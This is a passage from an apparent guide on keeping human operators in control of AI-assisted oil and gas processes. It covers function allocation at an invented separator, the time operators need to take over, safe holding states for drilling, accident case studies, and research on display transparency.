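*Safety by Design*, a 2026 book that Johnsen co-edited, presents meaningful human control as a framework in which people keep their authority, awareness and ability to intervene. *How Can We Keep Humans in Control of Autonomous Systems?* (Aarset, 2026) quotes Johnsen's argument that taking people off the bridge or out of the loop is not enough to make autonomous vessels safe. Johnsen believes designers must understand the operators' work and build the technology around it.

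Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues for concentrating on people because operators will intervene less often but in harder and more urgent situations, a reason close to Bainbridge's. That is a good reason both to support operators well and to avoid making them the only barrier.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Johnsen and Park used a literature review, expert interviews and accident cases, and did not measure whether operators catch more errors in systems designed their way. They take aviation as a model because of its safety record and its long use of human factors research. But aviation also develops control software to high integrity, so human factors research alone doesn't explain its safety record. Markussen and colleagues infer the need for automatic barriers from the weaknesses of human detection, and report no trial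 of such barriers against AI errors.

Automatic barriers also have drawbacks. They need a measurable sign of danger and a safe state to move to, they can act when nothing is wrong, and each one is another system for operators to understand. "Meaningful human control" is a loose term, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* aims to align several seemingly diverging ways of putting it into practice. A company that adopts the term should specify what information, understanding, authority and time its operators will have.

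The two positions are closer than they first appear. Johnsen and Park rank safety measures by the hierarchy of controls, which puts removing a hazard first, then substitution, engineering controls, procedures and training, and finally protective equipment, so a technical barrier comes before an instruction to stay alert. Markussen and colleagues recommend human-centred design and call it the first line of defence. In the concluding chapter of *Safety by Design*, Johnsen and Bjørneseth also trace safety to the interaction of technical, organisational and human parts, not to the behaviour of frontline workers alone.

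A company can follow both approaches, relying on automatic barriers for some dangers and on people for others. Where separate sensors can measure the danger and a shutdown is safe, the barrier should act by itself, and the operator should be able to trigger it early but not block it. Where no sensor can measure the danger, or a shutdown would create a new one, the company depends on people and must design for them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to fund first. For the separator, automatic barriers should come first because the shutdowns already exist and extra alarms are cheap. For a drilling rig with no reliable automatic way to recognise every kick, the driller's information and training should get more of the budget.

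### The division at the separator

The company's first draft puts the AI in automatic mode for both set points. The level set point passes the third step of the procedure because a wrong value moves the liquid, alarms sound at 30 and 70 per cent, and the shutdowns have their own sensors. The pressure set point fails that step. On the night of the sand blockage, the AI kept the level normal by raising the pressure, and nothing independent of the AI drew attention to the problem.

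The company gives the choice of pressure back to the operator, who sees the AI's forecast but no recommended value. Having to raise the pressure three times in one night gives the operator a reason to wonder why. The company also adds an alarm in the control system that sounds when the outlet valve is more than 80 per cent open. During the blockage, the valve moved from half open to fully open in four hours. If it opened at a steady rate, the alarm would have sounded after about two hours and 24 minutes, roughly two hours before the shutdown.

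The AI may apply its own level set points between 45 and 55 per cent. The control system enforces this range, so a fault in the AI cannot widen it. Outside the range, the operator chooses the set point using the forecast. This removes most of the 72 approvals per shift and reserves the operator's judgement for unusual conditions. However, operating at the top of the range leaves less time to respond if the level rises. At 1.5 percentage points a minute, the level goes from 55 per cent to the high alarm in 10 minutes and to the shutdown in 20, compared with about 13 and 23 minutes from the normal level.

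To catch a faulty level sensor like the one in the earlier example, which read ten points too low, the company has the control system compare its own sensor's reading with the shutdown sensor's. An alarm sounds if the two differ by more than five percentage points.

| Function | What the AI does | What the operator does | What would reveal an error without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a level set point from 45 to 55 per cent | Interprets the data, decides and acts | Supervises | Level alarms and separate shutdown sensors |
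| Choosing a level set point outside that range | Forecasts the flow | Decides and acts | Measured flow, level alarms and separate shutdown sensors |
| Choosing the pressure set point | Forecasts the flow | Decides and acts | Measured flow and the alarm on the outlet valve |
| Recognising a faulty level sensor | Nothing | Investigates the alarm | Comparison of the two level sensors |
| Cutting back a well | Forecasts the effect | Decides and acts | Level trend and measured flow |
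| Shutting down at 15 or 85 per cent | Nothing | Can trigger the shutdown early but not block it | Separate shutdown sensors |
| Switching off the AI | Nothing | Decides and acts | The switch works on the control system's own hardware |

The company also schedules each operator to set the level by hand for the first hour after taking over the process screens, for a total of two hours per shift. This should give them a feel for how the vessel is responding that day, but the company treats the arrangement as a trial because there is so little evidence on schedules for manual control.

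The company starts with the AI in advisory mode and allows automatic set points only after the operators have helped test the new alarms. *Automation and autonomous systems*, a report by Johnsen, Holen and colleagues for the Norwegian regulator, found that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users. The company keeps the reasons for each row with the table, and repeats the third and fourth steps whenever the supplier wants to widen the AI's range or add a function.

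## Checking that the operator can take over in time

At the invented separator, the operator now decides when to cut back a well, what pressure to hold and when to switch off the AI. Giving the operator these functions helps only if there is enough time to carry them out, and designers can easily take that time for granted. Bergh (2025) summarises what Havtil sees as companies push AI into operations, including the assumption that humans will always intervene if the AI fails. When Havtil audited automated drilling at the oil company Vår Energi, it learned that the company expected its crews to monitor the system and step in when necessary. The regulator had learned from earlier audits that people can do this safely only if the equipment and the organisation make it possible.

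The article *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* quotes the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren, who says that meaningful human control requires authority, situation awareness and time, and is more than "a symbolic emergency button". Time is the easiest of these to check on paper.

### Time available and time required

The time available runs from the first detectable sign of a problem to the last moment when action still helps. The time required is how long the operator takes to respond, plus the process lag, which is the delay before the plant reacts:

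time required = notice + understand + decide + act + process lag

The operator can take over in time only if the time available is longer than the time the operator needs. Timing starts when the sign of a problem appears on the display, even if nobody is looking at it. A company that starts timing when the operator notices the sign leaves out the time taken to notice it, which automation tends to lengthen.

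At the separator, a level of 65 per cent is clearly wrong, because the AI may not choose a set point above 55. Action has to be complete by 85 per cent, when the shutdown closes the inlet. The level can therefore rise by 20 percentage points, which gives

time available = 20 ÷ rate of rise

in minutes, with the rate in percentage points a minute. If the level rises by 0.5 points a minute, the operator has 40 minutes. At 4 points a minute, the operator has five.

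Johnsen and Park say that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. An operator who cuts back a well must also wait for the liquid already in the pipe to reach the separator. If that takes three minutes, the operator needs 13 minutes in total.

| Rate of rise (points a minute) | Time available (minutes) | Margin (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 7 |
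| 1.5 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | −8 |

The operator can handle a rise of at most 20 ÷ 13, or about 1.5 percentage points a minute, which was the rate on the night of the sand blockage. An operator who reacted at 65 per cent would have finished just in time, but one who waited for the alarm at 70 per cent would have had only ten minutes and finished three minutes late.

Warning the operator earlier helps far more than getting the operator to respond faster. On the same night, the new alarm on the outlet valve would have warned the operator about two hours before the shutdown. The alarm would not help if a slug of liquid suddenly arrived from a well, because the level and the valve position change almost together, and the operator may have only five minutes to respond.

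At the separator, a late response only results in lost production. The calculation matters more where the operator is the only barrier, because a negative margin there means the company has no barrier.

### Where the ten minutes come from

Johnsen and Park take the figure from EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm system design. As they describe it, the guide specifies that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, which leaves ten minutes for each.

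Johnsen and Park compare this with two faster cases. In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds shortly after take-off and lost all engine power. Its pilots took two minutes to decide what to do and then landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park consider two minutes an exceptional minimum for decisions under duress, since the pilots had long experience and an excellent cockpit layout. The other case is the automatic radar plotting aid, which helps ships avoid collisions and takes one to three minutes to identify a problem. Johnsen and Park argue that nobody should expect a person to be quicker in a less structured environment.

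None of these figures measures how long an operator takes to take over from automation. The radar figure describes a machine rather than an operator. Six alarms an hour is a limit on workload. It implies an average of ten minutes between alarms, but one alarm may take two minutes to deal with and the next half an hour. The pilots knew almost immediately that they had lost their engines, so they spent very little of their two minutes noticing the problem.

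Johnsen and Park use the ten-minute figure loosely. They give a typical range of two to ten minutes for handling an unexpected situation, and say that nobody should blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new one. Ten minutes is a reasonable rule of thumb for a first check. A more careful estimate will probably confirm that 40 minutes is enough, but if the operator has only five, the company should assume that the response will come too late until a test shows otherwise.

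The time of day matters too. Johnsen and Park note that the accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal all happened between midnight and five in the morning. Three cases prove little, but the paper also cites research that found a higher risk of accidents during night work. A company that measures response times only on the day shift may overestimate how quickly its operators respond.

### Estimating the time from the task

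The safety-critical task analysis from the previous section is a better starting point than a general figure. To estimate the time required, the analyst puts its steps on a timeline and gives each one a duration. Here is an invented timeline for a rising level in the separator:

| Step | What the operator does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Looks at the level trend and sees that it has passed 65 per cent | 2 |
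| Understand | Compares the flow from the wells with the position of the outlet valve, and checks what the AI has changed | 5 |
| Decide | Chooses which well to cut back | 1 |
| Act | Enters the change and confirms that the well's valve has moved | 2 |
| Process lag | Waits for the liquid already in the pipe | 3 |

Understanding takes the longest, partly because the operator has to work out whether the AI caused the rise. An operator at the same plant without AI would need less time, so a company that copies old response times into the safety case for a new AI system will underestimate the time required.

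The durations should come from watching several operators handle the problem in a simulator, or at least from talking it through with them at the screens. People who describe a task from memory can easily forget interruptions, such as phone calls.

The check also needs the spread of response times, not just the average. Suppose that response times at the separator follow a bell curve with an average of 13 minutes and a standard deviation of four. At 1.5 points a minute, the operator will be late 47 per cent of the time, even though the time available is slightly longer than the average response. The operator will be late 4 per cent of the time at 1 point a minute and 98 per cent at 4 points a minute. Real response times probably have a longer tail than a bell curve, because an operator who starts with the wrong explanation can hold on to it for a long time.

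Petro-HRA is a more formal way to make such estimates. It is a method of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Its developers adapted it for the petroleum industry from a method for nuclear power. Analysts define an accident scenario, collect information from operators and break the response down into tasks. They then look for possible errors, estimate the probability of failure and suggest ways to reduce it.

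The method's 2017 guideline starts from a failure probability of 1 per cent per task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as training, stress, display quality and time. The time factor depends on how the time available compares with the time required. Plenty of extra time divides the probability by 10, limited time multiplies it by 10, and barely sufficient time multiplies it by 50. If there is too little time, the guideline treats failure as certain.

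At 1.5 points a minute, the separator operator has barely enough time, so the method would give a failure probability of 50 per cent if everything else were normal. At 4 points a minute, the failure probability would be 100 per cent. Training and good displays can reduce the time required, but once there is too little time, no other factor in the calculation can compensate.

The multipliers are too coarse for the second digit of the result to be meaningful. The analyst also has to judge whether a margin is "limited" or "barely sufficient", and two analysts may disagree. The main benefit is that the analyst has to write down when timing starts, when it stops and what the operator does in between.

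### A rig that drives off position

Operators sometimes have to take over within about a minute. Many floating drilling rigs stay above the well by dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls thrusters. A pipe called the riser connects the rig to the blowout preventer on the seabed. In a drive-off, a fault in the positioning system makes the thrusters push the rig away from the well. If the rig moves too far before the crew disconnects the riser, the strain can damage the riser and the well.

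The Petro-HRA guideline contains a hypothetical drive-off that analysts worked out with positioning operators. In this scenario, the operator has about ten seconds to detect the problem. The displays show the thrusters heading for full power, and an alarm sounds when they reach 80 per cent. The operator can also hear the thrusters and the standby generators starting up. Another alarm appears when the rig is three metres out of position.

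The diagnosis takes about five more seconds. The operator then judges there is no time to look for the cause, presses a stop button for each thruster, and presses two more buttons together to start the emergency disconnection. An automatic sequence seals the well and releases the riser in about 30 seconds.

These times add up to 45 seconds, not counting the decision and the button presses. Another published figure for the disconnection is about 40 seconds in shallow water, which makes the total 55 seconds. The rig also has the least room to move in shallow water, because a small movement strains the shorter riser more.

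The crew can respond in a fraction of Johnsen and Park's ten minutes because it has made most of the decision beforehand. Each well has operating guidelines that divide conditions into stages. In the yellow stage the crew stops work and prepares to disconnect, and in the red stage it disconnects. The operator has to compare a few readings with a limit, and machinery does the rest. The guidelines still leave some things to judgement, such as how to evaluate the wind direction.

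The ten and five seconds are estimates for an alert operator in an invented scenario. Someone near the end of a quiet night watch could easily need 40 seconds to notice the thrusters, which would bring the total in shallow water to 85 seconds. A company should therefore also compare the time available with how long a slow response would take.

Time pressure also leads operators to make emergency disconnections that aren't needed. An emergency disconnection cuts through whatever is inside the blowout preventer, and recovering the well afterwards is slow, expensive and sometimes risky. Broyde and colleagues found 73 emergency disconnections in two databases of incident reports and concluded that many were unnecessary and resulted from human error.

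Some rigs disconnect automatically when the calculated position crosses the red limit, and this worked in at least one real drive-off on the Norwegian shelf. But Chen and colleagues point out that the positioning software may place the rig inside the limit after it has left. The automatic disconnect then does not trigger. The operator has to realise within the same few seconds that the position on the screen is wrong, which is much harder than reacting to an alarm.

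### Two accidents with time to spare

People may fail to take over even when they have enough time. In the Macondo blowout and the Marshall pipeline rupture, both in 2010, people had instruments, training and more time than the separator operator usually gets. Neither accident involved modern AI.

On the evening of 20 April, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig tested whether the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure in the well and watched whether it stayed down. The pressure in the drill pipe repeatedly rose again, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew decided that heavy fluid higher up was causing the reading. They checked a second line, saw no flow there, and accepted the test at about eight o'clock. They then resumed replacing the heavy mud in the well with seawater.

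The presidential commission that investigated the blowout, in which eleven people died, reconstructed the next two hours from the rig's data. With the pumps running at a constant rate, the pressure in the drill pipe should have been falling, but at about 9.01 pm it began to rise. At 9.08 the crew stopped the pumps for another test, and the pressure rose again. At about 9.30 they stopped the pumps again to look into an odd pressure difference. Mud came up onto the rig floor at about 9.40, and the first explosion followed at about 9.49.

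The crew had almost 40 minutes between the first rise in pressure and the mud on the floor, which is as long as the operator has in the slowest separator example. Two levels of situation awareness appear to have failed. During the first test, the crew saw the pressure but misunderstood what it meant. Later they seem not to have noticed the slow rise until about 9.30, though the people who could have confirmed this died. Holen and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Roberts and colleagues, which also found that the drilling crew did not understand critical signals and had an inadequate idea of how the pressure tests worked.

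The Marshall accident lasted much longer. At 5.58 pm on 25 July, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan, in the last stages of a planned shutdown. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, leak-detection alarms sounded in the company's control centre in Edmonton. Staff there attributed them to column separation, a pocket of vapour that can form when pressure in a pipeline drops and that also disrupts leak detection. Pumping in more oil would fix column separation, and they restarted the line twice the next morning.

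The operators learned about the leak more than 17 hours after the rupture, when an employee of a local gas company phoned. Of the oil that escaped, 81 per cent did so during the two restarts.

The operators in Edmonton perceived the alarms but misunderstood them. Their projection was therefore wrong too, as they expected the pressure to recover once the pipe was full. Its failure to recover during the restarts should have counted against their explanation, but a large pocket of vapour could also account for low pressure. They had little reason to reconsider, even with more time, because their explanation fitted both the alarms and the failed remedy.

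Failures of perception are also common. Johnsen and Park cite a review of 23 supply ship accidents in the oil and gas industry. Poor perception of the situation was a cause of 13 of them. A company that looks only at failures of perception will try to fix them with more alarms, which would not have helped in Edmonton.

A time limit on explanations might have helped. Enbridge required staff to stop the line if they could not resolve an apparent column separation within ten minutes, but staff did not follow this rule during the restarts. Such a rule lets the operator act before understanding the problem. At the separator, the company could tell operators to cut back a well if they can't explain a level above 65 per cent within three minutes, and to look for the cause afterwards. This would shorten the second step of the timeline from five minutes to three and the time required from 13 minutes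 to 11. The rule would also reduce production somewhat whenever the cause was harmless, so managers have to support operators who apply it, or operators will not follow it, as happened at Enbridge.

### Safe Mode Management

Another solution is to slow the process down when the automation fails. Holen and colleagues' interviewees described drilling systems that switched themselves off when they reached their limits. Safe Mode Management is meant to make the handover gradual instead. When something unexpected happens, the system goes into a temporary safe state rather than shutting down abruptly, so the operator has time to understand the situation before taking manual control. Havtil describes this approach in an account of an article on human oversight of AI-based drilling systems by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute NORCE.

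The most precise definition comes from a project that is developing a standard interface for drilling automation. D-WIS's *Drilling Process Protection* gives two triggers, the failure of an automated control function and the loss of the connection between a supplier's application and the rig's operating system. The handover then goes as follows:

1. The rig's operating system detects the failure or the lost connection.
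2. It runs a series of actions that put the drilling machinery in a state that is safe for the current operation.
3. It holds this state for at least a few tens of seconds.
4. The driller regains control, even if their situation awareness was low when the failure occurred.

The second step depends on the operation because stopping everything is often dangerous in drilling. Mud flowing up the well creates friction, which adds to the pressure at the bottom. If the pumps stop, the friction disappears and the pressure drops, which can let fluid from the rock into the well. A drill pipe that stands still may also get stuck.

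The safe state needs to be built into the rig's own control system, because an application that has crashed or lost its connection can't trigger it. The separator's "off" switch is on separate hardware for the same reason. The idea has support from industry, and the programme of the Virtual Drilling Conference and Exhibition's *Drilling Automation* session lists a paper on it by NORCE researchers, the equipment maker National Oilwell Varco and the drilling software company Sekal.

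D-WIS combines Safe Mode Management with two other protections. A safe operating envelope keeps commands from both software and the driller within limits the well can tolerate. Fault detection, isolation and recovery monitors the drilling process for abnormal situations. When it detects one, it immediately acts to keep the process as safe as possible, then looks for the cause, isolates the problem and tries to recover. If isolation or recovery fails, Safe Mode Management can take over.

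Some of this is already in use. DigiWells' *2025 Friday show* (2025), a presentation from a Norwegian drilling research centre, reports that a system with fault detection and a safe operating envelope would be on all floating rigs on the Norwegian shelf by the end of that year. It also reports that 9 per cent of wells using related early-detection software needed a technical sidetrack, a new path around a problem in the hole, compared with 30 per cent otherwise. These claims come from people connected with the technology and are about preventing trouble, not how well drillers take over.

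### How much time a safe state has to provide

A few tens of seconds may be enough for a driller to put down a phone and take hold of the controls, but understanding a crisis can take ten minutes. The definition sets only a minimum, so a rig can hold the safe state for longer, but a supplier could meet the definition with 30 seconds. A company should therefore ask for a safe state that lasts as long as the time required in its own task analysis.

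NORCE's plans for autonomous drilling rely on this handover. In *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*, Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues (2021) compared a system that never needs human help, which may be necessary in space, with one that depends on a person when the software can't recover by itself. They chose the second because a rig always has a driller, whom they call a fallback "pilot".

Their software chooses the series of actions *A* that should reach the planned depth soonest:

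expected time = Σ *t*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*e*) × *m*(*e*)

The first sum adds up how long each action *a* takes. The second multiplies the probability of each possible incident *e* by the time needed to fix it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fast drilling takes 10 hours and has a 20 per cent risk of an incident that takes 24 hours to fix. The expected time is 10 + 0.2 × 24, or 14.8 hours. If slower drilling takes 12 hours with a 5 per cent risk of the same incident, the expected time is 13.2 hours, so the software chooses to drill more slowly. In simulations, it drilled aggressively when things went smoothly and more cautiously when conditions deteriorated or observations became erratic.

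This caution often gives the driller more time too, but only as a side effect. The formula includes the hours lost to an incident but not the time the driller has to respond. Two plans could have the same expected time even if one leaves the driller five minutes to respond and the other leaves 30 seconds. Cayeux and colleagues also excluded managed pressure drilling and well control, where a late takeover can be especially serious.

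Cayeux, Macpherson and colleagues (2023) write in *Drilling Systems Automation* that automated advisors can reduce the driller's situation awareness, and that systems that detect and react to incidents must therefore support the driller. Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems human centred design in drilling and wells* likewise lists support for the transition between automatic and manual control and clear information about the system's state as important safety factors.

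### Three scenarios from NORCE

Mihai and colleagues use three "what if" scenarios to explore how AI could contribute to an incident. In the first, an autonomous drilling system makes decisions from uncertain data, and the driller doesn't understand them well enough to intervene in time. In the third, a planning tool built on a language model produces a plan with errors, and people misuse it because they don't understand the model's limitations. People usually have more time to check a plan than to stop a drill, so this scenario is mostly about whether they understand the model.

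In the second scenario, an operator supervises an AI-based system for managed pressure drilling. In this kind of drilling, a seal closes the top of the well around the pipe, and the returning mud passes through an adjustable valve called a choke. Closing the choke raises the pressure throughout the well. The operator risks losing situation awareness because the basis for the system's decisions is not visible enough.

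Invented numbers show how that could happen. The pressure at the bottom of the well has three parts:

bottom pressure = weight of the mud + friction + pressure from the choke

Suppose that the pressure at the bottom of a well is 330 bar, of which the weight of the drilling fluid contributes 300 bar, friction from pumping it 20 bar, and the choke 10 bar. Below 325 bar, fluid enters the well from the rock, and above 340 bar, the rock fractures. When the pump stops and the friction disappears, the AI closes the choke until it contributes 30 bar, which keeps the total at 330 bar. An operator who sees only that the choke pressure has tripled may mistake this for a fault and open the choke to bring it back to 10 bar. That would lower the bottom pressure to 310 bar and let fluid in.

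If the AI fails at this moment, the safe state must hold the choke at 30 bar, because restoring the choke's last normal value would cause the incident the safe state is meant to prevent. The handover display must also show the driller why the pressure is so high before the driller touches the choke.

These scenarios are thought experiments, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they would occur. The Research Council of Norway describes a separate project to improve how control software for managed pressure drilling responds to equipment and sensor failures, human errors and incidents in the well.

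### A holding state for the separator

The separator can have a holding state too, because the wells can flow more slowly for a while. If the AI fails or loses its connection, the control system keeps the last set point and reduces the flow from the wells until the level rises by no more than 1 point a minute. From 65 per cent, this gives the operator 20 minutes instead of the five available at 4 points a minute. The operator needs 13 minutes, so the slower rise leaves a margin of seven.

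The holding state has to start quickly. Every minute at the original rate uses up four of the 20 points. If the control system takes *d* minutes to slow the rise from 4 points a minute to 1, the total time available is

*d* + (20 − 4*d*) ÷ 1 = 20 − 3*d*

A one-minute delay leaves the operator 17 minutes, and a two-minute delay leaves 14. A delay of more than about two minutes and 20 seconds leaves less than the required 13 minutes. Liquid takes three minutes to arrive from the wells, which is too long, so the control system would have to partly close a valve near the separator inlet before cutting back the wells.

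The choice of trigger matters even more, because Safe Mode Management, as D-WIS defines it, starts when a control function fails or a connection drops. If the AI sends a plausible but wrong set point, neither has happened, so the process continues at full speed. The company therefore adds a trigger that doesn't depend on the AI's condition. The control system slows the flow whenever the level passes 65 per cent.

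A low trigger will also slow the flow on some nights when nothing is wrong. The company could raise the trigger to 70 per cent, but that would leave only 15 points, or 15 minutes at the slower rate, even if the holding state started instantly. If it started more than about 40 seconds late, the operator would again have too little time.

### When nothing safe will hold

Some processes can't be paused safely. A rig in a drive-off keeps moving even after the thrusters stop, and may drift further with the wind and current. When fluid enters a well from the rock, it keeps flowing in after the driller stops the pumps, until somebody closes the blowout preventer. In such cases, only timely emergency action can make the process safe.

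If the time available is too short for a person, an automatic barrier should act, as in the previous section. If no sensor can trigger one reliably, the company could drill more slowly, so that problems develop more slowly, or keep the driller in manual control during the most dangerous steps. Under manual control, the driller needs less time to understand the situation, having already followed what the process was doing a minute ago, but the process lag stays the same.

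The crew sometimes can't disconnect immediately, however quickly the operator recognises a drive-off, because the blowout preventer may be unable to cut the equipment inside it, such as steel casing or sand screens. The driller knows what is in the well, but the positioning operator may not, so the two have to talk before anyone presses the disconnect button. The time required must include this conversation. If the total is then longer than the time available, the remaining option is to run that equipment only when a loss of position is unlikely, for example in calm weather and with no maintenance under way on the thrusters or their power supply.

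## Designing displays, alarms and explanations

The separator operator needs 13 minutes to deal with a rising level and spends five of them working out what is happening. A display that cut those five minutes to two would let the operator handle a rise of 2 percentage points a minute instead of about 1.5. A bad display can add minutes, for example by hiding the position of the outlet valve among messages from the AI.

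### Four steps of human-centred design

Human-centred design starts from what operators have to do and what they can manage, and fits the technology to that. Markussen and colleagues list four activities, which the designers repeat until the result meets the users' requirements. For an AI monitoring screen at the separator, they could look like this:

1. Specify the context of use. One operator watches the process screens for six hours, often at night, and may have anything from five to 40 minutes to respond to a problem.
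2. Specify the requirements. Each one describes something the operator must be able to do, in a form that somebody can check. An operator who looks back at the screen after ten minutes should be able to tell within 30 seconds what the AI has changed and which way the outlet valve is moving.
3. Produce a design. Operators try out sketches and a working prototype while the supplier can still change the layout.
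4. Evaluate it. Operators face the sand blockage in a simulator without warning. If they notice it only when the level alarm sounds, the designers go back to the second or third step.

The context also determines how much to show. For urgent decisions, Markussen and colleagues suggest a few essential values, visual or audible cues, and a short description of the proposed action. Operators with more time can use more information.

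Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, recommend writing down the users' needs and the system's limits before design begins, so that designers can trace every later requirement to that document. They reviewed only nine papers from the petroleum literature and found little empirical evidence on specific design measures. Markussen and colleagues call the process effective, citing research and experience from the Norwegian shelf. That evidence supports the process as a whole, but a company still has to find out whether its own screen works.

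### Trends, relations and forecasts

For perception, the operator needs trends and limits more than single numbers. On the night of the sand blockage, a reading of 50 per cent would have looked normal for four hours. A trend of the outlet valve, with the 80 per cent alarm limit marked, would have shown a steady climb towards that limit. Saghafian and colleagues also favour trends that show normal and deviating patterns, because an alarm without context makes a problem hard to diagnose.

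Understanding depends on how the measurements relate to each other. If the flow through the outlet rises in proportion to the valve opening and to the square root of the pressure drop, the control system can calculate

outlet capacity = flow ÷ (valve opening × √pressure drop)

Suppose that 100 cubic metres an hour normally leave through a half-open valve with a pressure drop of 4 bar. The capacity is 100 ÷ (0.5 × 2), or 100. One hour into the blockage, the valve is 62.5 per cent open. If the flow and pressure drop are unchanged, the capacity has fallen to 80. By the end, the valve is fully open, the AI has raised the pressure drop to 4.84 bar, and the capacity is about 45. The level and flow look normal throughout, even though the outlet has lost more than half its capacity. Designers call displays built around such relations ecological interfaces. Without one, the operator has to work out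 the relation mentally from three separate readings.

To support projection, the display can extend the level trend forward with a band showing the uncertainty. At 65 per cent and rising by 1.5 points a minute, a single line reaches the shutdown limit after 13.3 minutes, just longer than the operator needs. But if the rate could be between 1 and 2 points a minute, the level may reach the limit in anywhere from 10 to 20 minutes. An operator who sees the whole band knows to cut back a well before looking for the cause.

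### Measurements that bypass the AI

AI software often cleans the data before using them, removing spikes and filling gaps with estimates. A screen that displays the cleaned data shows the operator the process as the AI has interpreted it. If the level sensor at the separator stops sending values, for example, the software may fill the gap with the 50 per cent that its model expects. The operator then sees a steady 50 per cent, which agrees with the AI only because the model supplied it.

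The screen should take its measurements directly from the control system and draw the AI's estimates differently, for instance as a dashed line. Because a fault in the control system can distort these measurements too, the screen should also show the reading from the separate shutdown sensor.

Operators need deep process knowledge to interpret raw measurements, and Markussen and colleagues usually rank it above knowledge of the algorithm. A situation is dangerous because of the state of the process, whatever caused that state. Someone who understands the outlet can recognise a blockage whether the AI is working, failing or switched off. Knowledge of the algorithm helps only with the algorithm's own errors, and it may be out of date after the next software update.

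This argument rests on engineering experience, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of knowledge in a control room. When separator pressure rises, the operator also needs to know whether the AI raised it, and even an operator who knows the process well cannot tell if the screen does not show the AI's actions.

### Transparency and explainability

Transparency means showing in real time what the system detects, what it is doing and what it will do next. At the separator, the screen might show that the AI predicts more liquid from well 3, has lowered the level set point to 47 per cent to make room, and is due to raise it back to 50 at half past two. This directly supports situation awareness, and the operator can read it at a glance.

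Explainability means showing the reasons behind an output, so that the user learns how the system works and when it fails. An explanation might add that well 3 usually sends a surge of liquid after a restart, and that the training data contain no restarts after more than two days at a standstill. The operator will probably learn more from this when the process is quiet than when the level is at 68 per cent, so it makes sense to show the AI's actions on the main trend and its reasons one click away.

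In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out that researchers use "transparent" with two opposite meanings. In human factors research, it means that the user can see into the automation, while in fields such as remote control it means that the user sees through it, as if it were not there. They consider the Boeing 737 MAX an example of the second meaning. Its developers deliberately made an automatic flight-control function invisible to the pilots, and that function played a central part in two fatal crashes. A company that orders a "transparent" AI should specify what the operator is supposed to see.

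### What transparency did in experiments

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most relevant test. The two researchers, who also found no trade-off from more automation, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of local automation, such as controllers and protective functions for individual components, and participants performed better with them. In the third, automation carried out procedures for the whole plant and had dedicated displays, and the benefit did not appear.

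*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), gives more detail. With the component displays, operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations and rated the work as less complex. In the third experiment, the displays showed the current step of the automated sequence, its alerts, and its past and ongoing actions. With these displays, operators detected fewer deviations and checked less of the system information than without them.

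One plausible reason is that a separate screen about the automation takes attention away from the process. But the type of automation changed along with the displays, so the experiments can't confirm this. Until somebody tests it, a designer would do better to mark the AI's actions on the level trend than to give the AI a separate page.

The review covers 17 experiments, nine of which measured situation awareness. Some of these found that transparency improved it, others found no difference, and none found a loss. Workload increased in only two of the experiments, which is reassuring because extra information could easily have added work. However, more than half of the experiments had a military setting, 12 used people who were not experts in the task, and only the nuclear study came from a process plant. One experiment found better awareness when it was measured with SAGAT but not with SART,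 which is another reason to distrust self-ratings such as SART.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected awareness and performance in this setting but not workload. Koen van de Merwe also contributed to the DNV survey, so its advice on transparency is not independent of much of this research.

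Instructions given beforehand can make an aid more transparent. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told 72 students which factors an aid considered before they used it to steer a simulated ship. The aid recommended a turn and was right in 28 of 32 cases. The students steered more safely and followed the advice more often than people in an earlier experiment, who had followed an aid of about the same reliability only 71 per cent of the time. However, the new aid also took the rules of navigation into account, so better advice may partly explain the improvement.

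In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues displayed the aid's confidence in each recommendation and found no benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from confidence information in a task with uncrewed vehicles. A label such as "87 per cent confident" therefore seems a poor use of screen space. The band on the level forecast may work better because it shows the operator how soon to act, but that is untested.

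### Explanations and wrong advice

The students in the ship experiments trusted the aid too little, so anything that made them follow it more often was an improvement. After months of correct advice, the separator operator is more likely to trust the aid too much. Explanations then have to help the operator reject wrong advice, and recent evidence on whether they do is discouraging.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Without explanations, people accepted 69.9 per cent of the correct advice and rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct advice and rejected 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice, which was almost no change.

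Overall, the share of correct decisions rose from about 62 per cent without explanations to 65 per cent with them, but accepting all of the AI's advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time. A company that measured only the overall share would conclude that explanations help people check the AI, although participants caught no more of its errors with them. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, which means participants could barely tell good advice from bad in either case.

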